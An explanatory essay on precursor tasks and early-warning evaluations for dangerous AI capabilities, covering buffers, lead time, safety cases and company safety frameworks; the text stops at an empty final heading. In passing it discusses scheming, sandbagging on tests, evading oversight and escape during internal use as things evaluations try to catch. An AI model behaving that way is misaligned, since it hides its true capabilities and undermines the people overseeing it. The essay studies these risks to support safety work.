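# Precursor Tasks as Early Warnings of Dangerous AI Capability

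## What a precursor task is and how the warning is meant to work

A precursor task is an easier test that an AI model should pass well before it gains a dangerous capability. The companies that build the most advanced models use such tasks as an early warning. The reasoning is that when a model starts to pass them, it is getting close to the dangerous capability, but its developer still has time to tighten security, restrict who can use the model, or stop training.

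Developers need a warning because they do not choose a model's abilities one by one. They train it on a large body of text and other data, and it can gain abilities they did not seek along with the ones they wanted. Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, wrote for Google DeepMind that general-purpose models may learn dangerous capabilities by default, and gave cyberattacks, skilful deception and weapons design as plausible cases. Developers cannot determine from their plans for a model exactly what it will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, quote OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that until the company trains its next model, predicting what it can do is "a fun guessing game".

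So developers test their models and decide beforehand which results would matter. A threshold capability is the level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm and needs stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a typical example, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harm does not necessarily follow when a model crosses such a level, but under Anthropic's definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, the risk rises if the existing safeguards stay unchanged, so the developer must upgrade them.

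The idea became company policy only recently. Shevlane's phrase "early warning system" dates from May 2023. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that September. It was an early example of a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic set its tests to trigger slightly below the level of capability that worried it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024 and called such tests "early warning evaluations". Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind would run them often enough to have notice before a model reached the threshold. The rules have changed considerably since then (Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026), but the early texts explain the logic of the warning most plainly.

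### Why testing for the danger itself falls short

Testing directly for the threshold capability in biological weapons would mean asking beginners to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing the two groups. Developers run similar trials with a harmless stand-in for the weapon. The model's uplift is how much more successful the group with the model is. The Frontier Model Forum ranks these trials as the most realistic tests available, but legal and safety limits keep testers away from the real steps, so even the best trial measures a proxy. The trials also cost so much that running one for every new model may not be feasible.

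Cheaper tests also take time. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it gives the model six attempts at each software task, around a thousand runs in all. The runs take about a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and people must check whether the model cheated.

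The more serious problem with a direct test is timing. It gives a positive result only when a model with the threshold capability already exists, and some of the danger begins then, before any release. Anthropic listed two risks that come from merely possessing such a model: someone may steal it, or it may escape during internal use. Anthropic also warned that the safeguards for higher levels may depend on research breakthroughs. A company that learns of the problem on the day the capability appears would have to invent its defences while already holding the model. An earlier signal is appealing because, as Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, early awareness gives researchers time to study a risk thoroughly and to develop and install protections.

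### One example from start to finish

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete a week-long software project, about 40 working hours, on its own. The project is harmless, but it is a convenient stand-in for a threshold capability because the time a skilled person needs is a natural measure of the difficulty of software work.

The developer picks three kinds of precursor task. The easiest is fixing one bug, the next is adding one feature to an existing program, and the hardest is finishing a one-day project (about eight hours of human work). The developer collects a few dozen tasks of each kind, since a single success may be luck. Together, these tasks form an early-warning evaluation, a set of tests for how close a model is to a threshold capability.

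Before testing any models, the developer sets the alert threshold, the result that triggers closer study or preparation, at finishing half of the one-day projects. The first model fixes most bugs and adds some features, but fails every one-day project. The second handles features well and finishes one in five of the one-day projects. The third finishes six in ten, which is above the threshold, so the developer starts work on the safeguards needed for a model that can complete week-long projects.

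The warning gives the developer a safety buffer, which is the gap in ability between the alert threshold and the threshold capability. Here the buffer runs from eight hours to 40, a factor of five. METR (2024) wanted dangerous capabilities on a continuous and evenly spaced scale partly so that developers could state the buffer in units of that scale. With three unrelated quizzes instead of a scale, nobody could tell whether the last step was short or long.

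In terms of time, the developer has gained lead time, the interval between the alert and the arrival of the threshold capability. The buffer alone does not fix it. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the length of software task that the best models could complete half the time was doubling between one and four times a year. Take success half the time as the mark for both the one-day and the week-long project. A factor of five is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 doublings. The lead time is then

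2.3 doublings ÷ 4 per year ≈ 7 months, or 2.3 doublings ÷ 1 per year ≈ 28 months.

The same buffer gives either about seven months of warning or more than two years, depending on the pace of progress. Seven months may be plenty of time to write a new usage policy but far too little to secure a data centre against a foreign intelligence service.

The example also shows why developers use precursors. Testing the week-long project directly requires building many such projects and measuring how long people take to complete them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The best models had progressed beyond the one-day project,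 but the direct test for the week-long one was not ready.

The alert can fail in two ways. Suppose the fourth model scores three in ten on the one-day projects because the test machine lacks a program they need. No alert goes out, and a customer then watches the same model finish a week-long project. This is a miss, because the model has the threshold capability and the developer got no alert. Or suppose the third model sets off the alert and the developer spends a year preparing, but no model completes a week-long project in that time. This is a false alarm if the alert was meant to cover a year.

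The mention of a period matters, as the stricter definitions of Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, make clear. Howe forecasts when small models gain a skill during training, and defines lead time as

lead = t(event) − t(alarm),

where the event is the moment at which the skill passes a fixed mark. An alarm after the event earns no lead, and an event without any alarm is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of alarms among training runs in which the skill never arrives. But some of those runs merely stopped too soon and would have gained the skill with more training, and Howe treats an alarm on such a run as legitimate. A company faces the same ambiguity with its models. An alert that nothing has followed after 12 months may be wrong, or it may be early, and only a period fixed beforehand can separate the two.

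A false alarm wastes money and delays a product, while a miss can leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may therefore lean towards sending too many models on to closer testing.

Precursor tests are also useful when they give no warning. When the first model fails every one-day project, the developer concludes that it cannot do a week-long one and releases it with ordinary safeguards. A conclusion from test results that a model lacks the threshold capability is called a rule-out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical use of dangerous-capability tests at Google DeepMind, where the results support an argument that the model lacks the ability to do severe harm and so needs no special protections. A low score can support that argument only if the testers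 got the model's best work out of it.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and it can change test results greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit a common kind of memory error in software. The model at first succeeded on 5% of the cases. Another team then gave it better tools and working procedures, and it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with several attempts. If a developer had set the alert threshold at 50%, the first team would have reported the model as safe even though it could pass the threshold with better tools and procedures.

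### The four assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart break the method into steps. The developer works out how future models could cause harm, decides which capabilities would appear before the dangerous ones, designs tasks for those, tries to get the model to do them, and halts development or deployment if it succeeds, until precautions are in place. For the warning to arrive in time, four things must hold:

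1. The easier skill comes first.
2. It comes early enough.
3. The test detects the skill when it is there.
4. Developers test models often enough.

Each of these is an empirical claim about how models gain skills or how people test them, and could hold for software but fail for virology.

In the software case, it seems clear that the easier skill comes first, since a week-long project is full of bugs and a model that cannot fix one is unlikely to finish. Barnett and Thiergart similarly expect a model to manage basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door. But they argue that nobody could rigorously justify the assumption in general when they wrote, because researchers understood too little about how capabilities arise. A model might be able to do a dangerous task in a way that doesn't require the precursor skill. The two skills might also share a cause. If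 a change in training taught models to notice and repair their own mistakes, they might become able to complete one-day and week-long projects at the same time, and the precursor would give no advance warning. The warning's reliability therefore depends largely on whether the threshold capability requires the precursor or the two have merely improved together in past models.

A precursor task that comes before the dangerous capability is no help as a warning if the gap between them is tiny. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. They put no limit on progress per calendar month, since AI systems that automate research could speed up the growth of those inputs. The assumption therefore supports a buffer in capability but does not guarantee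 lead time. AI could progress smoothly from the one-day project to the week-long one and still do so in a few weeks. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic and see no method for predicting the size of the gap or even whether there is one.

Detection depends on elicitation, and also on simpler matters such as whether the model is willing to attempt the task. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that a model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous-looking task that it could perform, and the tester would then record a failure. Models rarely refuse to fix bugs but might often refuse precursors to weapons work, so testers have to separate unwillingness from inability before they count the score.

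How often is often enough depends on the size of the buffer, and the early frameworks allow a small calculation. They measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model of equal ability would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x and promised a test after every 4x increase. The worst case is a model that falls just short of the alert threshold at one test. By the next test its effective compute has grown fourfold, the threshold capability lies sixfold above the starting point, and the alert comes with a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 to spare. Google in 2024 aimed for 6x on both counts, which in the worst case leaves almost nothing. (Both companies also planned tests tied to three-month periods, to catch gains from fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run.)

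The calculation assumes the buffer is known. If Anthropic's true buffer had been 3x when the company believed it was 6x, a model could have passed the threshold capability between two tests, even if both were on schedule. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish this case from a worse one, in which the dangerous capability appears without its expected precursor and no testing schedule helps. Developers could learn which case they are in from a record of past alerts and what followed them. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart found no such record, and they doubted that developers would have many model generations to build one before the dangerous capabilities arrived.

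## What passing or failing a precursor can prove

Without a record of past alerts, developers have to reason from how the precursor task relates to the threshold capability. The task may test a necessary component, which is a skill a model must have to reach the threshold capability, at least by the route considered. Or it may be a correlated indicator, which is a task that is not part of the threshold capability but whose scores have risen with it in past models. For a model that breaks into computer networks unaided, finding flaws in software is plausibly a necessary component, while a mathematics exam is at best a correlated indicator.

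If a precursor skill is necessary for a threshold capability, a model that lacks the skill cannot have the capability, so failing the precursor task rules the capability out. Passing does not show that the model has the capability, because a model can have the precursor skill and lack everything else the capability requires, much as most people who can drive could not win a race. This is awkward for an early-warning evaluation, which raises an alarm when a model passes, because only a fail supports a firm conclusion.

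### An example with 100 models

Suppose developers have built 100 models, 10 of which have T. All 10 pass the test for P, and so do 40 others.

| | Has T | Lacks T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes P | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Fails P | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A developer who knows only that a model passed should put the chance of T at 10/50, or 20%, up from 10% before the test. After a fail, the chance is 0/50. Four in five models that pass lack T, but this is acceptable because a pass only triggers closer study. The test halves the number of models that need closer study without missing a dangerous one.

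Now suppose that one of the 10 models with T fails. Then 51 models fail and one of them has T, so the chance of T after a fail is 1/51, or about 2%. That figure is low partly because T is rare. Suppose the test still fails one in ten models with T and five in nine of the others, but a later set of 100 models includes 50 with T. Five of those 50 fail, along with about 28 of the other 50, so the chance of T after a fail rises to 5/33, or about 15%. If P were strictly necessary and the test never failed a model that had it, the chance would have stayed at zero however common T became. So it matters a great deal whether a component is truly necessary or only nearly so.

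Even a necessary component can be useless as a warning. If all 100 models have P, a pass leaves the chance of T unchanged at 10%. If only the 10 models with T have P, a pass proves that a model has T, but the warning comes too late for anyone to prepare because no model has P without T. Developers need a component that some, but not all, of the models without T have, so some passes will be false alarms.

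### Scores that have only risen together

Correlated indicators support weaker conclusions but cost far less. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail the leading ones, relies on them heavily. The developer sets maximum scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on cheap tests in dangerous fields. One suggested test consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. Human experts score 79% on it, and two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, scored 57.4% and 73.1%. If a model scores below every maximum and has had no special training on chemical or biological data, it counts as safe to build and release with respect to catastrophic risks.

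A low score on programming puzzles is some evidence that a model can't make a weapon. Making one doesn't require solving such puzzles, but models that scored low on them have been weak at nearly everything else too. METR calls simple benchmarks only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, so it sets the maximum scores low. Under the template, developers also publish two numbers for each threshold capability: a score below which they are confident that a model lacks it, and their best estimate of what a model that has it would score. A score between the two is only weak evidence of whether the model has the capability.

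The condition about chemical and biological data shows where the correlation is likely to fail. A model trained on genetic sequences could be very bad at programming and still help somebody design a pathogen. A new training method could have the same effect in other fields. If a developer starts rewarding models for thousands of hacking exercises, the models' hacking skill may rise sharply while their exam scores barely change, and an alert threshold based on older models would then be triggered too late. Barnett and Thiergart therefore want forecasters to track architecture, data quality and training set-ups as well as computing power. Howe, whose forecasts concern small models, tells laboratories to re-certify an alarm after any change in training method that could alter when the skill appears.

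Correlated indicators have one advantage over necessary components. They don't depend on anyone having guessed how the model would do harm. A model with very low general ability is unlikely to manage T by any route, including routes nobody has listed. Under METR's template, a developer can make this argument by comparing a model's general capabilities with those of another model that has already gone through the full tests. The argument works well for weak models but fails at the frontier, where no stronger model exists for comparison.

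### Splitting a capability into indispensable parts

Pistillo and Stix propose basing the warning only on necessary components. Developers would split each dangerous capability into "but for" skills, which are simpler skills without which a given action is impossible. Developers would then arrange these skills in zones along a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The proposal draws on the event trees that engineers use in nuclear safety.

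The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with its developers' aims. At the harmless end, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason about other people's power over it, and then about the need to undermine their oversight. In later zones, it can pursue goals covertly and lie about its own abilities, eventually even under strong oversight. Each skill depends on simpler ones. For example, a model cannot reason about undermining oversight if it cannot reason about others' ability to affect it.

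Companies had already broken some capabilities down into precursors. Anthropic's precursors to autonomous operation included gathering resources and self-replication, and OpenAI had a similar list. Pistillo and Stix object that the companies' thresholds cover only some of the early signs, differ from firm to firm, and are levels of ability that need not be causally linked. Under their proposal, a developer would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as tests revealed it, before releasing the model.

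*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies turn the list of components into a common standard, and considers several objections. Researchers may understand capabilities too poorly to draw up an accurate list, experts may never agree on one, and models may improve faster than anyone can revise it. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard. Pistillo replies that industry, government and academia can start with the parts they agree on, working through a faster body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and refine the list later.

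That answers the worry about speed fairly well, but the worry about accuracy less well. Failing one necessary component is enough to rule out a capability, so the list of components doesn't have to be complete. However, the component must truly be necessary, and agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that. In the scheming example, once a model can lie about its abilities, it may also fail later tests on purpose (known as sandbagging), so failing those tests is weaker evidence.

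### Necessary by which route?

Pistillo and Stix explain their idea with a thief who wants to empty a vault. To pick the lock, the thief needs locksmithing, which takes precision, skill with tools and knowledge of locks. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. But a thief who bribes a guard for the combination can get the money without locksmithing.

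Whether a skill is necessary depends in this way on the route a model takes. The skills that every route requires tend to be basic, like seeing the vault, and a capable model probably has them already, so they no longer give any warning. Specialised skills give better warning, but a model may not need them if it takes a different route.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes a proxy task with the same weakness. Its example test for whether a model could survive and copy itself on the internet at a profit is whether the model can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A model that fails this test might still make money by selling software or defrauding people.

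The route also depends on who else takes part. A model that attacks a network alone needs every skill the attack requires, but a model that helps a criminal needs only the skills the criminal lacks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends defining the threat first, such as software developers with no security expertise attacking critical infrastructure, and then working out which capabilities the model would need. Those capabilities would be different if the attackers were security experts.

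Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify claiming that competence at the proxy task is necessary for human misuse, if they understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify this claim for an AI system acting on its own, because it might work in inhuman ways that don't require that competence.

### Proxy tasks in safety cases

Developers have to address the question of necessity when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and Clymer and colleagues set out the usual steps. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists strategies by which users or the model could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out the strategies. The developer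 shows that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability, and that the model will not acquire it during use. Finally, the developer argues that the red team is roughly as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies these steps to cyberattacks. In its example, the danger is that a model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver searches a target system for a hidden string of characters. The tasks count as adequate if a model's failure to reach the set score implies that this danger is not a concern.

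An implication of that kind holds only if the task tests a necessary component of the dangerous capability. Yet Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as feasible tasks on which performance is *correlated* with that capability. They would accept a task because it resembles the necessary steps of an attack, or because it strongly predicts success for some other reason. A task that is only a strong predictor cannot support the implication, because a model can fail it and still have the dangerous capability, like the model in the example above that failed P but had T. They recognise part of the problem. Their template treats each claim as true once the evidence supports it, but they suggest that later versions attach probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument.

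*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how such a calculation could begin. The evaluator draws a graph of capabilities with arrows for how they depend on or influence one another, designs tasks for each, turns the results into probabilities, and combines them. Where the arrows stand for strict dependence, there is a simple upper limit. Suppose a route requires two skills, and the evaluator gives the model a 60% chance of having one and a 5% chance of having the other. The chance that it can follow the whole route is at most 5%. If there is a second route, and the model has a 20% chance of having the least likely skill on it, the limit for T becomes 5% + 20% = 25%. In general,

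Pr(T) ≤ the sum, over all routes, of the lowest Pr(P) on each route.

The sum must include every route, and a route nobody thought of adds an unknown amount. An arrow that stands only for influence gives no limit.

Goemans and colleagues try to keep the list of routes short by starting with the attacks that require the least skill. If a model cannot help with these, they argue, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is sensible as long as attacks that are easy for people are also easy for models. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is always true, and suggest that a language model trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Goemans and colleagues also warn that developers under commercial pressure may pick tasks their model does badly at. Such tasks are easy to find, but failing one is not evidence of safety unless the task is necessary for the dangerous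 capability.

### How a fail can reassure falsely

There are four main ways for a model to fail a precursor test and for the developer to be wrong to relax:

1. Another route exists, and the model has T without P.
2. The test missed the skill, and the model has both P and T.
3. P and T arrive together, so the last fail comes just before the model gains both.
4. The model jumps between tests, gaining P and then T before anyone looks again.

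When there is another route to the dangerous capability, or the test missed the precursor skill, the model being tested is already dangerous despite failing. When the precursor and the dangerous capability arrive together, or capability jumps from one model to the next, the failing result was correct for the model tested, and the developer's mistake was to rely on it for the next model. Better testing of the current model would not prevent that mistake.

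To guard against missed skills, METR's template calls for developers to show that a task is "robustly" beyond the model. They should try as hard to make the model succeed as a malicious actor with full access to it would, using fine-tuning, extra tools and several copies of the model working together. A run may also fail for a reason unrelated to the skill, and even fine-tuning can mislead. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a hypothetical model that solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations. If evaluators fine-tune it on examples solved with exact mathematics, it will try simulations less often and may do worse than before.

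Simultaneous arrival is a problem even when P is beyond doubt necessary. Necessity means that T cannot come before P, so

lead time = t(T) − t(P) ≥ 0,

and nothing in the logic prevents the lead time from being zero. It will be zero whenever P is the last missing piece. Suppose a model can plan an attack, write the code and hide its tracks, but cannot find the flaw that lets it in. Finding flaws is then an excellent test for ruling out the attack, and a useless one for early warning, because the model can attack as soon as it passes. Barnett and Thiergart add that better elicitation can raise P and T at once, and that a model which barely fails every component task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt, with no further training.

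*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends testing at regular intervals of general capability to guard against jumps in capability. If a new architecture makes a model skip past the next interval, evaluators should also test versions with less computing power to fill the gap. This helps only if the versions are otherwise comparable and the capability grows predictably across them.

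Clymer and colleagues put more weight on a margin of safety. If a model fails much easier versions of the dangerous task, it will not be dangerous even if testers moderately underestimated its abilities or it improves moderately afterwards. They rate capability tests as strong evidence when the margin is wide enough. But they expect the argument to stop working for models that can automate half of all cognitive work, because such models would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more sceptical, stating that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can establish any upper limit on what a model can do. Their claim is much more convincing for a model that fails narrowly than for one like GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, which hardly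 anyone thinks has a hidden ability to cause a catastrophe, so taken literally it goes too far.

### Testing the target itself

Given these doubts, evaluators might test for T directly instead of testing for precursors. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) recommends doing so wherever possible. Apollo had designed its precursor tests to capture necessary components of scheming, but found that they predicted the results of its direct tests poorly. A direct test avoids arguments about components and lets the model reach T by a route the evaluators did not foresee, but it does not remove the doubts about elicitation.

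Apollo Research asks evaluators to try a direct test before relying on a precursor, though it concedes that a direct test is not always possible. Scheming is fairly easy to test directly because the model can deceive people in an invented setting where nothing is at stake. A direct test is harder for biological weapons because testers are not allowed to carry out the real steps.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, instead proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passes might still lack the real capability, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it, and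 act on that assumption. Teams can then design cheaper tests that they can argue are prerequisites for passing the limit eval, and treat failure on any of them as evidence that the model lacks T.

The claim that a cheap test is a prerequisite for a limit eval can be checked, unlike a claim about the real weapon, because evaluators can run both tests on the same models. A single model that passes the limit eval and genuinely fails the cheap test refutes the claim. Confirming it takes longer. In the 100-model example, all 10 models with T passed P. But even if a quarter of all models with T failed P, 10 independent ones would all pass with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Real models are far from independent because companies train them in similar ways, so 10 passes out of 10 is weaker evidence than it would be from independent models.

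Apollo's advice is therefore sound for deciding whether a finished model has T, when a harmless direct test exists. But following it gives no advance warning. A developer who wants warning still needs an easier task, and would benefit from building the direct test first so they can check the easier task against it.

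## Early-warning tiers in safety frameworks

A well-chosen precursor task protects people only if a developer has agreed to run it and act on the result. Developers record these commitments in their safety frameworks, and the European Union has a code of practice on the subject. Google DeepMind has kept the early warning as a formal step. Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer it started with, and OpenAI sets its alerts at the dangerous levels themselves. None of the three now publishes a figure for the size of its buffer.

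### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google builds its framework around capability thresholds called critical capability levels (CCLs). To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines the CCL as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has CCLs for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research.

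Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, using early-warning evaluations for each kind of harm. It gives later versions a lighter check after each round of further training. Staff look at the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores, and may rerun some of the automated early-warning tests. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the model's risk.

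Google designs its alert threshold to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level (CCL) before the next full assessment. In Google's February 2025 framework, the early-warning tests had a specific alert threshold. Under version 3.1, the threshold may also draw on expert judgement and other information. Google can therefore raise an alert over evidence that the tests don't cover, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it should have raised one.

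It is also unclear how much time the alert has to cover, because the current framework, unlike the 2024 one, sets no fixed interval between tests. Google says only that it may test more often, or adjust the alert threshold, if fast progress makes the buffer inadequate. The framework's glossary describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, which doesn't suggest a wide buffer.

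When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, analyses the risk with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on security against theft of the model and limits on misuse, such as monitoring and user verification. Because Google cannot always tell in advance which specific safeguards will be appropriate, it may not choose them until a model reaches the CCL, which would waste much of the lead time.

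If the available safeguards might not be enough, the 2025 framework gave Google the stronger option of putting deployment or further development on hold until they were. The passage on response plans in version 3.1 no longer mentions this option. An alert can still delay a launch, since an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before an external release. Further development mainly depends on adequate security, and Google can meet that condition by matching the security that other companies apply to similar models.

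Version 3.1 also lets Google respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL. This is reasonable when the tests turn out to be easier than their designers thought. But an alert is meant to occur before a model reaches the CCL, so falling short of the CCL cannot by itself justify moving the threshold. Google's condition is stricter, but it doesn't define "distant". A developer who raised the threshold after every alert would eventually have no buffer left. In 2025 Google responded to the same situation by adding assessments and leaving the original alert in place.

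A change to one of Google's CCLs makes the alert for that level more important. In 2025, a model reached the lower CCL for machine-learning research if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. Now a model reaches it only after its use has caused that acceleration, so reaching the CCL no longer gives Google the advance warning it wanted.

Google aims to inform governments when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It states no similar aim for early-warning alerts, so it does not commit to the early reporting that Pistillo and Stix propose.

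### The lower tier added in 2026

Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm. Google has defined two so far. A model reaches the TCL for weapons when it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a significant attack. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning the ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the model's own deployment. A model reaches it when Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

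The weapons TCL probably works as an early warning. A model that can help cause a catastrophic attack could presumably help with a smaller one, and if capability grows gradually, the ability to help with the smaller one comes first. The stealth TCL is less clearly an early warning, because the CCLs above it concern speeding up or automating AI research, and a model could be an excellent researcher without being any good at evading oversight. Google treats the stealth TCL and the research CCLs as increasing levels of risk, but stealth is not obviously a component of research ability.

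The stealth TCL has almost the same definition as a February 2025 CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Google now defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. Its early-warning tests still measure how close a model is to a TCL, but there is no alert threshold that must trigger a response plan before the model reaches it. Once a model reaches the stealth TCL, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including risk from internal use, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

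### What Anthropic kept and dropped

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024. It explains in the changelog to its current policy that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that staff relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That assumption now looks less safe, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

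From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required it to argue that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds before keeping its ordinary safeguards. The policy kept the fourfold testing interval but allowed six months of accumulated improvements from further training between tests, up from three. The earlier schedule had forced teams to spend time running evaluations that they could have spent improving them. The change was a sensible trade, but "sufficiently far" has no unit of measurement, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model qualifies.

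The same revision included something very close to a pure precursor tier. Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but the safeguards would not automatically apply. In March 2025 Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research into two levels: automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress. A model reaching the lower level could serve as an early warning of the higher one.

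The current version, 3.4, has neither the checkpoint nor a testing interval measured in effective compute. It has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training build known kinds of weapon, and the higher level if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The policy again has a single threshold for AI research. Anthropic comments that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it hasn't created such a precursor tier.

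A model can meet the research threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Because expected progress counts, a forecast can serve partly as an alert. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected future models, not current ones. This would not be possible under Google's CCL, which requires that the acceleration has already occurred. The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that no test result, fixed beforehand, would require the company to make the forecast.

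Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. These publication deadlines limit the time between tests only indirectly.

A warning also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay only in particular cases, such as when it has clear evidence that it leads all competitors in building highly capable models. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves. Even if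 that is right, a warning now gives Anthropic time to prepare but comes with no general promise to stop if the preparations fail.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented routes. The December 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels.

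OpenAI's framework requires no extra safeguards before a model reaches the High level. Its automated tests have preset scores, called indicators. A model that reaches one of these scores may already have reached the corresponding capability level, so the alert has no built-in buffer. More thorough testing follows.

High can still act as a warning for Critical. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, a plausible step towards a system that outperforms the researchers. At High, OpenAI adds security controls, and for biology and cybersecurity it also adds protections against misuse before external release. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the 2025 text, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. Without a plan for Critical, High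 is much less useful as a warning. The gap became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra.

OpenAI's wording there is at least cautious. A company that acts when it cannot rule a capability out doesn't have to wait for proof that the capability is present, so some inconclusive test results will lead it to take precautions.

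### Margins and forecasts in the EU Code of Practice

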